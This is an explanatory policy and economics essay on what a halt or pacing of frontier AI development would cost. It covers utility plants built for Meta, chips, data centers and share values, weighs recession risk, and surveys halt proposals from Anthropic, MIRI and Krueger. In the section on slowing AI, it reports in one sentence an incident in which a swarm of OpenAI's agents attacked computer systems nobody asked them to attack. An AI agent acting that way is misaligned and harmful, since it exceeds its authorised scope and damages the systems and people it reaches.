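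Louisiana has some need for spare plants as well. Entergy (2026) says its 2023 plan, drawn up before Meta arrived, already showed shortages starting in 2027. The company also tried to buy Cottonwood, a 1.26-gigawatt gas plant in Texas, to meet demand it says is unrelated to data centers. The purchase fell through because of the cost to customers, according to Straight Arrow News' *Louisiana utility’s plan to buy Texas power plant derailed over ratepayer cost*. Axios' *Report questions Entergy's Meta rate promise* (2026) describes a consultant's estimate that the purchase could have raised the average bill by $8 or more. If Meta had left by then, two of the plants built for it could have met the same demand.

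Fortune (2026) reports that the ten plants together would add more than 30 percent to the capacity of Louisiana's grid. A group of large industrial companies told regulators that Meta's first project alone would raise the amount of power Entergy needs in the state by about 30 percent, which implies that Entergy needed roughly 7.5 gigawatts before. US electricity demand grew by about 1.7 percent a year between 2020 and 2025. At that rate, demand from Entergy's other customers would take about 16 years to grow enough to use the output of the three approved plants, and about 41 years for all ten. If Entergy also closed 250 megawatts of old plants every year, those times would fall to about 6 and 19 years.

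New gas export terminals and steel mills could speed this up, but the 1.7 percent includes growth in data centers themselves, which a halt might end. A data center's most likely replacement is another data center, and S&P Global counts 173 planned in the Southeast over the next five or six years. Those would help if only Meta got into trouble, but after a halt they might not be built, and a data center moratorium would rule them out for as long as it lasted. Every utility with spare plants would then be trying to sell at the same time.

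Another difficulty is that the seven proposed plants cost about 70 percent more per kilowatt than the original estimate for the first three. If a halt ended the rush for gas turbines, a utility that needed a plant in 2035 might build one for less than Entergy still had to recover on an existing plant. Other customers could then use the electricity from Meta's plants, but they would pay more for it than if it came from a new plant.

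The power lines are easier to reuse. Entergy plans about 240 miles of high-voltage line linking southern Louisiana with the north of the state and Arkansas, which could carry surplus power to other buyers. Meta will pay in advance for the about 90 miles that run into Arkansas, and for the short lines and switching stations that serve its site. If Meta left, the local equipment might be of little use to anyone else, but other customers wouldn't owe anything for it.

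### Who would want the demand to continue?

| Energy asset | Who bears most of the loss if AI demand falls | Can others use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Utility gas plant built for a data center | Other customers, after any exit fee | Yes where power is short, slowly elsewhere |
| Utility transmission line | Other customers | Usually |
| Grid equipment the data center paid for | The data center's owner | Often not |
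| Independent plant or reactor on the grid | Its owner and lenders | Yes, at the market price |
| Off-grid plant | Its owner and lenders, or the data center if it must keep paying | Rarely |

A utility has a reason to want AI demand even if it expects its customers to pay for every plant. Energy Connects' *Meta's Need for Gas Power Boosts Entergy Spending by $14 Billion* explains that regulated utilities profit by building infrastructure and charging customers for it. After signing the second Meta deal, Entergy's parent company raised its forecast of sales growth to 8.5 percent a year through 2029, according to T&D World's *Entergy boosts four-year capex plan by $14B on back of Meta deal*. Arbaje estimates that the proposed projects would earn shareholders $8 billion over 20 years. A halt would threaten the next round of plants as well as the existing ones.

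Entergy has experience defending such interests. *Tracked changes* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that one of the company's vice presidents twice wrote or suggested changes to commissioners' motions that supported Meta and the carmaker Hyundai. Fighting a national AI policy is very different from lobbying a state commission for a gas plant, but Entergy's parent company could tell its more than 3 million customers in four states that a halt would raise their bills.

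After a halt, Louisiana's five elected utility commissioners would have to choose between raising customers' bills and making Entergy's shareholders absorb a loss on plants the commission had approved. To avoid that choice, they might prefer that Meta keep paying.

In 2025 about 28 industrial companies, including Dow, ExxonMobil and Shell, opposed the first three plants because they feared having to subsidize them. Once the plants are in the rate base, these companies have a reason to want Meta to stay, since Meta's payments reduce the share of the cost that falls on them. Industrial companies in PJM, where data centers have pushed up the price of power, have nearly the opposite interest. For a company with factories in both places, a halt could raise its electricity bill in Louisiana and lower it in Ohio.

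## What would different kinds of halt strand?

How much a halt would strand depends on what it forbids. Some proposals would restrict only the largest training runs, while others would end chip production or switch off data centers. Several of the best-known proposals would slow AI development without stopping it.

| Policy | What it stops | What would lose the most value | What would keep or gain value |
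|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Nothing outright, but companies have to develop better models more slowly | Shares whose price assumes very fast progress | Chips, buildings and power plants |
| Ban on training above a threshold | Large training runs | Shares in AI developers, planned campuses | Chips that can serve customers |
| End to production of training chips | The supply of new training chips | Chip designers, buildings still waiting for chips | Chips already running |
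| Data center moratorium | New data centers | Unfinished sites and the power plants meant for them | Existing data centers |
| Closure of existing sites | All computing on those sites | Chips and buildings | Power plants in regions short of electricity |

Ending chip production would not halt AI development by itself, because companies could keep training on the chips they have. Supporters of ending production usually want inspectors to monitor those chips too.

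### Where the computing power goes

AI developers use chips for research experiments, for inference, and for the final training runs that produce the models they release. A training ban would hardly affect the chips' owners if inference already took 80 percent of the computing, but they would need to find a lot of new customers if it took only 20 percent.

Developers mostly keep secret how much of their computing spending goes to research and training and how much to inference. The best outside estimate, by the research group Epoch AI, is two years old. It puts OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing at about $7 billion, with about $5 billion for research and training and $2 billion for inference. Less than half of the $5 billion went to final training runs for released models.

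*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a more detailed split, but only as an example of what a company could disclose. In the example, research that makes models more capable takes 64 percent of the computing, serving customers takes 21 percent, misuse detection and other research take 4 percent each, and 7 percent sits idle. Inference probably takes a larger share across the whole industry, since hyperscalers also run models for search, advertising and cloud customers who never train anything.

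The final training runs may need surprisingly little hardware. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. That includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. One reply points out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

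An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 69 million chip-hours. At the March 2026 rental price of $2.35 an hour, that costs about $160 million. The $30 billion of chips in the hypothetical campus would be nearly a million H100s at 2025 prices. If they could all work on the same run, they would finish it in about three days.

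A ban on final training runs would directly free very few chips. It would indirectly free far more from the experiments that lead up to those runs, because a company has little reason to test ideas for a model it is not allowed to train.

### Slowing AI without stopping it

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Developing these tools would not strand any assets, and the letter did not specify how governments should use them.

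Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

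Anthropic has already slowed down a little. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company has also delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Chips waiting for a training run can serve customers or run experiments. If they sat idle instead, six weeks would cost the hypothetical campus about $0.7 billion, since it writes off $6 billion of chips a year.

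The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, has proposed stricter domestic rules. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four options:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their computing on outside customers.
2. A rule that at least 70 percent of computing serves outside customers and at least 25 percent goes to safety research, with the results published.
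3. A rule that companies may use a model for AI research only some time after they finish training it, perhaps nine months.
4. A limit on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month, which independent assessors would check.

Only the temporary pause is a halt, although the 70 percent rule comes close, since the two minimums together leave at most 5 percent of computing for anything else. A company with the split in Dean and Larsen's example would have to raise the share of computing it provides to customers from 21 to 70 percent. It could keep all its chips running, but it might have to cut prices sharply to find enough buyers. In Dean and Larsen's own, milder example of pacing, work on capabilities falls from about two thirds of computing to a fifth, and customers get 51 percent.

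Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, would have developers agree not to push it below a certain level until they could monitor their models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers pretraining loss a good candidate for tracking progress. But Kaplan notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve problems. A company that reached the limit could move its chips to reinforcement learning, so hardly any hardware would lose value, and its models might keep improving.

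A company could also stop on its own. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a leading developer stop its capability research, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if nobody follows. This could cost the company more than a government halt would, because its customers could leave for rivals' newer models, whereas a halt that applied to everyone would leave the companies in roughly the same position relative to each other.

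### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published a draft treaty in November 2025 because it believes that superintelligent AI built with current methods could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a coalition led by the United States and China with these rules:

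- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility.
- Governments restrict research into better training methods.
- People can keep using existing AI models.

At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. Somebody with a legal, unmonitored set of chips could therefore run small experiments but could not realistically reach the banned amount of computation.

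The ban is very strict for today's developers. Meta's 54 days of Llama 3 training on 16,384 H100s amounted to about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, some 30 times the limit. A ban at 10²⁶ would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026, so it would have stopped or stranded little. Anthropic now wants regulation of large developers' models to start at 10²⁵ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), but models above that threshold would face rules rather than a ban.

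Under MIRI's agreement, a large campus could keep most of its chips running on inference. It would lose the extra value of the fast networks that let thousands of chips train one model together, since many kinds of inference need only small groups of chips. It would also have to let inspectors in, which some customers might dislike. Smaller data centers could do worse, because the coalition would gather chips into monitored facilities, and a few huge campuses would be easier to inspect than thousands of server rooms. A small operator could lose its chips to a bigger competitor even though its business was still legal.

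The halt might last for decades, so owners would have to replace their chips several times to keep their data centers running. The draft allows this, because it tracks new chips instead of banning them, but owners might not find it profitable. The halt would hurt AI developers more than landlords, because developers could no longer sell the prospect of a better model. The research restrictions would also affect the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to advance frontier AI.

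The agreement's main technical weakness is that better methods let developers do more with fewer operations. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. That is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such advances would make the agreement less effective, and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

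Even people who want to slow AI down disagree about a long halt. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that halting progress and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slowdown. A data center owner can wait out a six-month pause and then go back to using the same chips, but after five years those chips will have lost most of their value, even without a halt.

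### Chips that can't train

Governments could also stop the supply of training chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains why this is feasible. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues for targeting this supply chain because a chip factory is much harder to hide than a data center.

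Chip factories might not have to close. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that some factories that make AI chips also make phone chips, and proposes that inspectors check what they produce. Companies that design AI chips would lose much more than the factories would. Owners of existing chips might gain, because each chip that failed would make the rest scarcer.

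David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wants factories to make chips that can only run approved models. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, summarizes this "hardwired pause", which he and a team of 26 researchers designed. Governments would halt the production of training chips and have companies build the new chips instead. The new chips would also replace existing ones, so nobody could use a stolen or smuggled chip to train a better model. Krueger says this would not require trusting China or "tanking the U.S. economy".

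For hardware, the economic claim depends mostly on how quickly a halt takes effect. The four largest hyperscalers expect to spend about $730 billion this year. If 65 percent of that goes to servers and networking, as at Alphabet, and their existing stock of this hardware is worth 2.1 years of such spending, as in the earlier calculation, the stock is worth roughly $1 trillion. Scrapping all of it at once would destroy wealth equal to about 3 percent of a year's US GDP. If the government instead stopped sales of training chips and let the old ones run for five more years, aging alone, which owners would face even without a halt, would remove at least two thirds of that value before anyone had to scrap anything. About $330 billion would be left if chips lose 20 percent of their value a year, as the 2.1 figure assumes, and nothing under the five-year write-off used for the hypothetical campus.

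These figures include servers abroad and equipment unrelated to AI, and they leave out smaller companies. But the gap between a quick replacement and a slow one is too large for these errors to eliminate.

Replacing chips slowly is riskier, because chips that can train AI models would stay in use for years. Krueger's team estimates that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. The remaining 0.1 percent would be 20,000 H100-equivalents for every 20 million in the world. If one group somehow held all 20,000, it could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five months. A government worried about this would want to replace the old chips sooner, which would cost more.

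Somebody also has to make the new chips. A company called Taalas has built something similar, a chip with a single model permanently etched into the silicon. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) reports that Taalas's first chip ran a small version of Llama about 48 times faster than Nvidia's chips, on about 200 watts. That model has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior. The largest models have far more and would have to be spread over many chips, so the speed advantage may not carry over.

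A Taalas chip becomes outdated when its model does, which is a serious problem while leading models change every few months. A halt would largely remove that problem. With no better model coming, a company could order chips for an existing model and use them until they wore out. Krueger's plan might therefore cost less during a halt than buying the same chips would today.

Cheap hardwired chips would, however, hurt the owners of older chips by lowering the price of inference. They might also use less electricity per answer, in which case power plants would need many more users to sell the same output. Taalas's design doesn't use high-bandwidth memory, so memory makers would lose sales too. A delay between the last training chips and the first inference-only chips would leave finished buildings empty.

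Krueger's economic claim is therefore plausible for a gradual replacement, if the new chips arrive on time, but doubtful for a quick one. Neither would protect shareholders who bought shares because they expected better models. The effect on the wider economy would depend more on construction spending than on scrapped chips.

### Unfinished and closed sites

A data center moratorium would mainly threaten sites that companies have bought but not yet opened, such as those among Alphabet's $145 billion of unfinished assets. The damage would depend largely on whether the ban exempted projects that already had permits. If it did not, companies could send undelivered chips to existing data centers with spare power and cooling, but they could not move half-finished buildings. A utility might also finish a gas plant for a data center that was not yet allowed to open.

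Closing existing sites would cost far more. The owner of the hypothetical campus would lose up to $29.6 billion in its third year, minus whatever it could recover by selling the buildings and, if exports were legal, selling the chips abroad. Unlike a training ban, closure would also cut off customers who rely on AI for their work.

A government might still close sites if it decided that existing models were dangerous. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that once somebody has trained a dangerous system, restrictions on training matter less and governments have to control inference.

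Closure could also follow if inspection fails. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that companies or states might learn to disguise training as inference. If rival governments stopped trusting the monitoring, they could resort to switching off the chips and letting each other's inspectors confirm it, which would also end the income from inference. The cost of an international halt therefore depends partly on how well inspectors can tell training from inference, and spending on better monitoring now could save much more money later.

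### Do chips need better models to keep their value?

Investors paid for more than today's models, so a training ban could strand some of their investment even if, as its supporters can say, it leaves the chips running. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Anthropic was talking of a potential market of $30 trillion before it went public. That is roughly the size of the US economy, and existing models seem unlikely to earn that much.

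A standard formula for valuing a company shows how much this matters. If shareholders will receive *D* next year, the amount grows by *g* every year, and they demand a return of *r*, the shares are worth

*V* = *D*/(*r* − *g*)

With *r* at 10 percent and *g* at 6 percent, the shares are worth 25 times next year's payment. If a halt cuts *g* to 2 percent, they are worth 12.5 times that payment, so the shares lose half their value even though next year's payment is the same.

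A chip's value depends less on growth in the distant future, because the chip earns most of its income within about five years. The loss formula given at the start, *C* − *H*, can therefore produce a modest loss for a chip and a very large one for a share in the company that owns it.

Existing chips could hold their value or even gain if usage kept growing while few new chips arrived. Usage has room to grow because customers have not yet made full use of existing models. Businesses have had only months to adapt to the models released this year, and factory owners took decades to reorganize around the electric motor. Computing is also scarce. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, 2026) describes severe bottlenecks in the supply of AI chips.

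But a halt would first free a lot of computing from research. In Dean and Larsen's example, giving customers all the computing used for capability research would roughly quadruple their share, from 21 to 85 percent. If customers' use of computing doubled every year, they would absorb the extra capacity in two years. At 50 percent growth a year, it would take about three and a half years, and at 20 percent almost eight, which is longer than most chips stay valuable. Across the industry, the glut would be smaller if inference already takes a larger share of computing than in this example.

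During those years, companies would have little reason to build more data centers for AI, so the objection is right about new construction even if the reply is right about existing chips. The owner of a running campus could do fairly well under a training ban, while a company that had just bought land for its next campus might not.

Microsoft reports that demand exceeds supply, but cloud customers include AI developers that rent chips for training and experiments. A halt would remove that part of the demand, so the shortage does not establish that other demand would fill the data centers. If developers regularly disclosed how they used their computing, as Dean and Larsen propose, outsiders could see how much of the shortage came from ordinary customers.

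It would also help to know how customers respond to lower prices. Suppose that providers had four times as much inference to sell and cut prices until customers used it all. If a 1 percent price cut raises use by *e* percent, their revenue would change by a factor of

4^(1 − 1/*e*)

If *e* is 2, revenue doubles; if it is 1, revenue stays the same; and if it is 0.5, revenue falls to a quarter. Cloud companies could estimate *e* from their past price cuts, as long as they compared prices for the same model. Otherwise they would confuse the effect of a lower price with that of a better product.

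Share prices are only weak evidence so far. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent, to $98.85, in early trading on the day Amodei announced the 14-day wait, according to Parekh. Investors evidently did not see mild pacing as a disaster. But the shares had been volatile since their debut, and a short voluntary wait is a poor guide to the effects of a ban that could last for years.

Chip rents would be a better guide, because they reflect the value of the chips separately from the prospects of the company that owns them. If a training ban began to look likely and one-year rents for H100s held steady while AI developers' shares fell, that would support the view that chips would keep their value without better models. Long contracts for inference alone would be stronger evidence, especially if the customer had to keep paying during a training ban and lenders were willing to finance a data center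 campus on the basis of the contract.

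## Would stopping the buildout cause a recession?

If a halt caused a recession, it could also hurt people who own no AI shares and live nowhere near a data center. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI until March 2026, has been the most prominent person to warn of this. He said in November 2025 that reversing AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards", according to Asianet Newsable. He cited a Wall Street Journal report that AI investment had supplied about half of US economic growth in the first half of 2025.

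In May 2026 Sacks went further, writing that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" and that AI had supplied 75 percent of growth in the first quarter. Bove (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, finds a similar share in the government's data. GDP grew at an annual rate of 2 percent that quarter, of which 1.52 percentage points came from investment in information-processing equipment, software, and research and development.

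That category is much wider than AI, and includes an insurer's new laptops, a hotel chain's booking software and a drug company's clinical trials. Companies spent heavily on such things long before the boom. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, calculated in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* that nearly the same group of investments added 0.4 points to growth in an average year between 2007 and 2019. About 1.1 of the 1.52 points were therefore above that average.

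Shares of growth are also easy to misread. Consumer spending added 1.08 points in the same quarter, or 54 percent of growth, so technology investment and consumer spending together supplied 130 percent of it. Other parts of the economy, such as trade, subtracted the extra 30 percent. If the economy had grown at 4 percent, the same 1.52 points would have been only 38 percent of growth, though AI would have mattered just as much.

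Sacks also used a figure about investment to draw a conclusion about "stopping progress". But a training ban would not necessarily end construction, and the spending behind his figure would disappear only if the buildout ended, whatever the cause.

### Imports, and the difference between a level and its growth

GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports from spending. If Microsoft buys $1 billion of servers made in Taiwan, US investment rises by $1 billion, imports rise by $1 billion, and GDP stays the same. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that the AI investment boom gave demand an outsized boost in the first three quarters of 2025 but contributed less to GDP growth because of imports.

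If AI investment is a share *s* of GDP and a fraction *m* of it goes on imports, ending it all removes

*s* × (1 − *m*)

of GDP, before any knock-on effects. Suppose AI investment is 3 percent of GDP and 60 percent of it goes on imports. Its complete end then removes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 percent of GDP. That happens once. The economy is smaller afterwards, but the following year it can grow at its usual rate again.

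Growth depends on how much investment changes, whereas the size of the economy depends on its level. The same assumptions give these results for a year that follows one in which AI investment was 3 percent of GDP:

| AI investment this year | Direct effect on this year's growth |
|---|---|
| Rises to 4 percent of GDP | +0.4 points |
| Stays at 3 percent | None |
| Falls to 1.5 percent | −0.6 points |
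| Ends completely | −1.2 points |

In the second row, companies spend as much as they did at the peak, yet AI investment adds nothing to growth. AI investment could therefore stop supporting growth even if no one halts the buildout. Fortune (2025) reported a similar warning from Deutsche Bank, that AI spending was keeping the United States out of recession but could not stay "parabolic".

Suppose the economy had been growing by 2 percent a year, with 0.4 points from AI investment. If that investment ended completely, growth would fall to 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4 percent for a year, then recover to 1.6 percent. That would be an unpleasant year, made worse by laid-off workers cutting their own spending, but the economy would be very far from halting.

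The effect on the US economy also depends on what the companies stop buying. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, assumes that imports make up about 90 percent of spending on computers but only 10 percent of spending on construction. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026) puts the cost of a typical 200-megawatt campus at $8.2 billion, with two thirds going to computing equipment and one third to real estate and power. With Furman's import shares, about 37 percent of that cost would be spent on American output, four fifths of it on the buildings and power equipment. Canceling a $1 billion chip order would therefore reduce US output much less than canceling $1 billion of construction, though it would reduce output more in Taiwan and South Korea.

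### Furman's estimates

Economists on both sides of this debate have quoted Furman. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported Furman's calculation that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of GDP but 92 percent of its growth in the first half of 2025. Furman did not think at the time that growth would have been 0.1 percent without AI. He thought interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and guessed that growth elsewhere might have made up about half of the difference.

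Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's own model of the economy to compare the actual economy with one in which spending on data centers and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above trend by about 1.3 percent of GDP, and about 1 percentage point of that went to imports. In the model, the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. Together, the buildout and the stock market boom had raised GDP by 0.6 percent and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points, or roughly half a million people.

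If both reversed, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second, which Furman calls "nothing resembling a recession".

His figures differ from Sacks's mainly because they leave out ordinary technology spending and subtract imports. They also account for the Federal Reserve's response. Because the economy is already near full employment, extra spending on data centers leads the Fed to set higher interest rates, which discourages spending on other things, such as housing. If the data center spending stopped, rates could fall and some of that other spending would return.

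Furman's experiment is milder than a complete stop, though. It returns data center spending to its old trend, while a total ban on new data centers and their equipment would remove all of that spending, or about 2.5 percent of GDP. Because three quarters of it goes to imports, the direct loss would be about 0.6 percent of GDP, twice his figure for the buildout alone.

The exposure will also grow if the boom continues. Furman estimates that by the end of 2028 the buildout will have raised GDP by about 0.45 percent if spending levels off at the end of 2026, or by 0.7 percent if it keeps rising by half a percent of GDP a year. Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate at Columbia, projects far more spending, $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032. That averages 3.6 percent of GDP a year, a larger share than railroads took at their peak. At that rate, if imports still made up 75 percent of the spending,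 stopping completely would reduce GDP by about 0.9 percent.

Van Nieuwerburgh is also more alarmed about the present. "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers," he told Columbia Business School, which reports that AI infrastructure was driving nearly all US growth by late 2025. That share seems to count investment before subtracting imports, and it doesn't account for other growth that would have replaced the buildout. Both problems push the estimate up, so Furman's method is the better guide to what would happen if construction stopped, though it is less useful for predicting the effects of a panic.

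### The stock market

A fall in share prices could do more damage to the economy than the halt in construction. People spend a little more when their shares gain value and less when their shares lose value, which economists call the wealth effect.

Early in 2026, Bivens estimated how much a fall in share prices would reduce consumer spending. Share prices were then about 40 times companies' yearly earnings, and households owned about $40 trillion of shares. If prices fell to a more normal 30 times earnings, households would lose a quarter of that wealth, or $10 trillion. People cut their spending by about 2 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose, so spending would fall by $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP. He thought this would slow growth badly but probably not push a healthy economy into recession.

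Bivens's slides for the same talk, *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, give two reasons why the actual figure might be lower. Stock prices could take more than a year to fall, and AI-related companies account for only 50 to 60 percent of the market's gains since 2022. But 2 cents may be too low. The economist Menzie Chinn, in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), cites an estimate of 2.7 cents, which would mean the rising market caused about half of the growth in consumer spending in 2025.

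Mitra and Rapach (2026), in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, considered larger crashes for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. In their scenarios the S&P 500 falls by 25, 35 or 50 percent, and they find declines in consumer spending that are large by historical standards. They also find that spending responds more strongly to share prices than it used to. Applying 2 to 2.7 cents to $40 trillion of shares gives a rough idea of the amounts:

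| Fall in share prices | Loss to households | Cut in consumer spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | $6 trillion | $120bn–160bn | 0.4–0.5 percent |
| 25 percent | $10 trillion | $200bn–270bn | 0.6–0.8 percent |
| 35 percent | $14 trillion | $280bn–380bn | 0.8–1.1 percent |
| 50 percent | $20 trillion | $400bn–540bn | 1.2–1.6 percent |

The first row best matches a halt that hurts only the technology giants. The seven largest technology companies make up a little over 30 percent of the S&P 500, so if a halt halved their value and left other shares alone, the index would fall by just over 15 percent. The loss in that row, plus the 0.6 percent of GDP from a complete end to the buildout, comes to about 1 percent of GDP. An economy otherwise growing by 2 percent would still grow, though slowly.

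With a 50 percent crash, the total rises to about 2 percent of GDP. That would cancel out a normal year's growth, even without counting reduced spending by people who lost their jobs, so a recession would be likely. Sacks's warning therefore has some merit if a halt brings down the whole market, but much less if the damage stays within the AI industry, for which the seven companies are a rough proxy.

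It's unclear from past crashes how far the damage would spread. The US stock market lost about a third of its value in the autumn of 1987, and no recession followed. It lost about half between 2000 and 2002. Output fell only slightly in the recession of that period, but unemployment rose from about 4 percent to more than 6 percent.

### How an orderly decline becomes a disorderly one

The effect of panic is harder to calculate than the effects of lost wealth and lost construction, which follow fairly simple arithmetic. Chinn finds that the wealth effect of the autumn 2026 sell-off would not by itself turn growth negative. But he says a disorderly fall in the markets would also raise uncertainty and discourage spending everywhere, so he leaves the overall outcome open.

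When a downturn in one industry spreads, debt is usually the reason. Many internet companies had raised money by selling shares, so when they failed in 2001, the losses fell on shareholders and did not spread. In 2008, lenders had financed houses with enormous loans, and defaults weakened one lender after another. Early in 2026, Bivens found it reassuring that companies were still paying for most AI investment out of profits.

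Van Nieuwerburgh projects that capital expenditure by Oracle and the four big hyperscalers will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026, so they depend more on borrowing. They remain profitable, so AI in 2026 doesn't look much like housing in 2008. But losses from stopping the buildout would reach more lenders than they would have two years ago.

In November, Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh included such a bust among the risks he described, warning that falling share prices could bring a slowdown and "a more notable rise in unemployment" (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). The Fed's staff have begun to work through several scenarios for AI.

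Private forecasters mostly expect a slowdown. The consultancy Capital Economics predicts that AI investment will slow in 2027, then fall in 2028 and drag on GDP (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). It does not expect a recession as long as demand for AI services holds up, because projects take a long time to finish and technology companies have not hired many people (EconoTimes, 2026, *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*). A training ban that spares inference leaves demand for AI services in place, but closing existing data centers does not.

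### Could the government soften the blow?

Cutting interest rates is the quickest way to counter a recession. Inflation rose in October 2026 and many Fed officials wanted to raise rates further, but ending the buildout would reduce some of the pressure on prices along with demand. Many of the same officials blame data centers for some of the inflation, and Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that prices have climbed for the things data centers need, such as memory chips. A recession in which demand and price pressure fall together is easier for a central bank to handle than one caused by, say, an oil shortage.

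Other industries might also recover some of the money and workers that AI has absorbed. West (2026) told a Senate committee that AI was drawing capital away from manufacturing and other sectors. Furman's figures are consistent with this. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, factory construction fell by 22 percent, and office and warehouse construction by 13 percent each. Tariffs and half-empty offices would have discouraged builders anyway, so only part of that investment would come back.

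Rate cuts take months to work, and an electrician in rural Louisiana may not be able to take a job at a warehouse in Ohio. Government spending can reach such workers sooner. Bivens recommends larger unemployment benefits, food aid and child tax credits, and doubts the value of sending everyone checks. He warns that the 2025 tax law's cuts to food aid and Medicaid have weakened the programs that normally expand automatically in a recession.

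Furman's estimate of 0.6 percent already includes lower interest rates after the boom ends, so subtracting the effect of rate cuts from it would count them twice. Bivens's $200 billion and the 1.2 percent in the worked example don't include lower rates, so a competent policy response could make the actual losses smaller than those figures.

A gradual halt would reduce the risk of recession, up to a point. If the full 1.2 percent of GDP in the worked example disappeared in a single quarter, while the rest of the economy grew by its normal 0.4 percent, GDP would shrink by 0.8 percent, an annual rate of more than 3 percent. Spread over four years, the same loss would take 0.3 percentage points off annual growth, which few people would notice.

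Shareholders, however, would mark down AI companies on the day the government announced the plan, or as soon as they expected it, without waiting four years. Phasing in a halt therefore protects builders and suppliers much better than it protects the stock market, where the larger danger seems to lie. A government could reduce that danger by specifying exactly what it would still allow, because investors who know that inference can continue have less reason to sell everything.

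A macroeconomic model leaves out the risks of a slow halt. If the government is stopping AI development because it is dangerous, every extra year of development carries some of that danger, and companies may rush to train models before the deadline.

### Sanders's answer

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to stop data center construction and has called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). A podcast host suggested to him that stopping all AI data centers tomorrow would send the economy into an immediate recession.

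Tangermann (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers* that Sanders did not dispute the premise. He replied that the companies "should have thought about that" before spending so much on a technology that their own leaders call dangerous.

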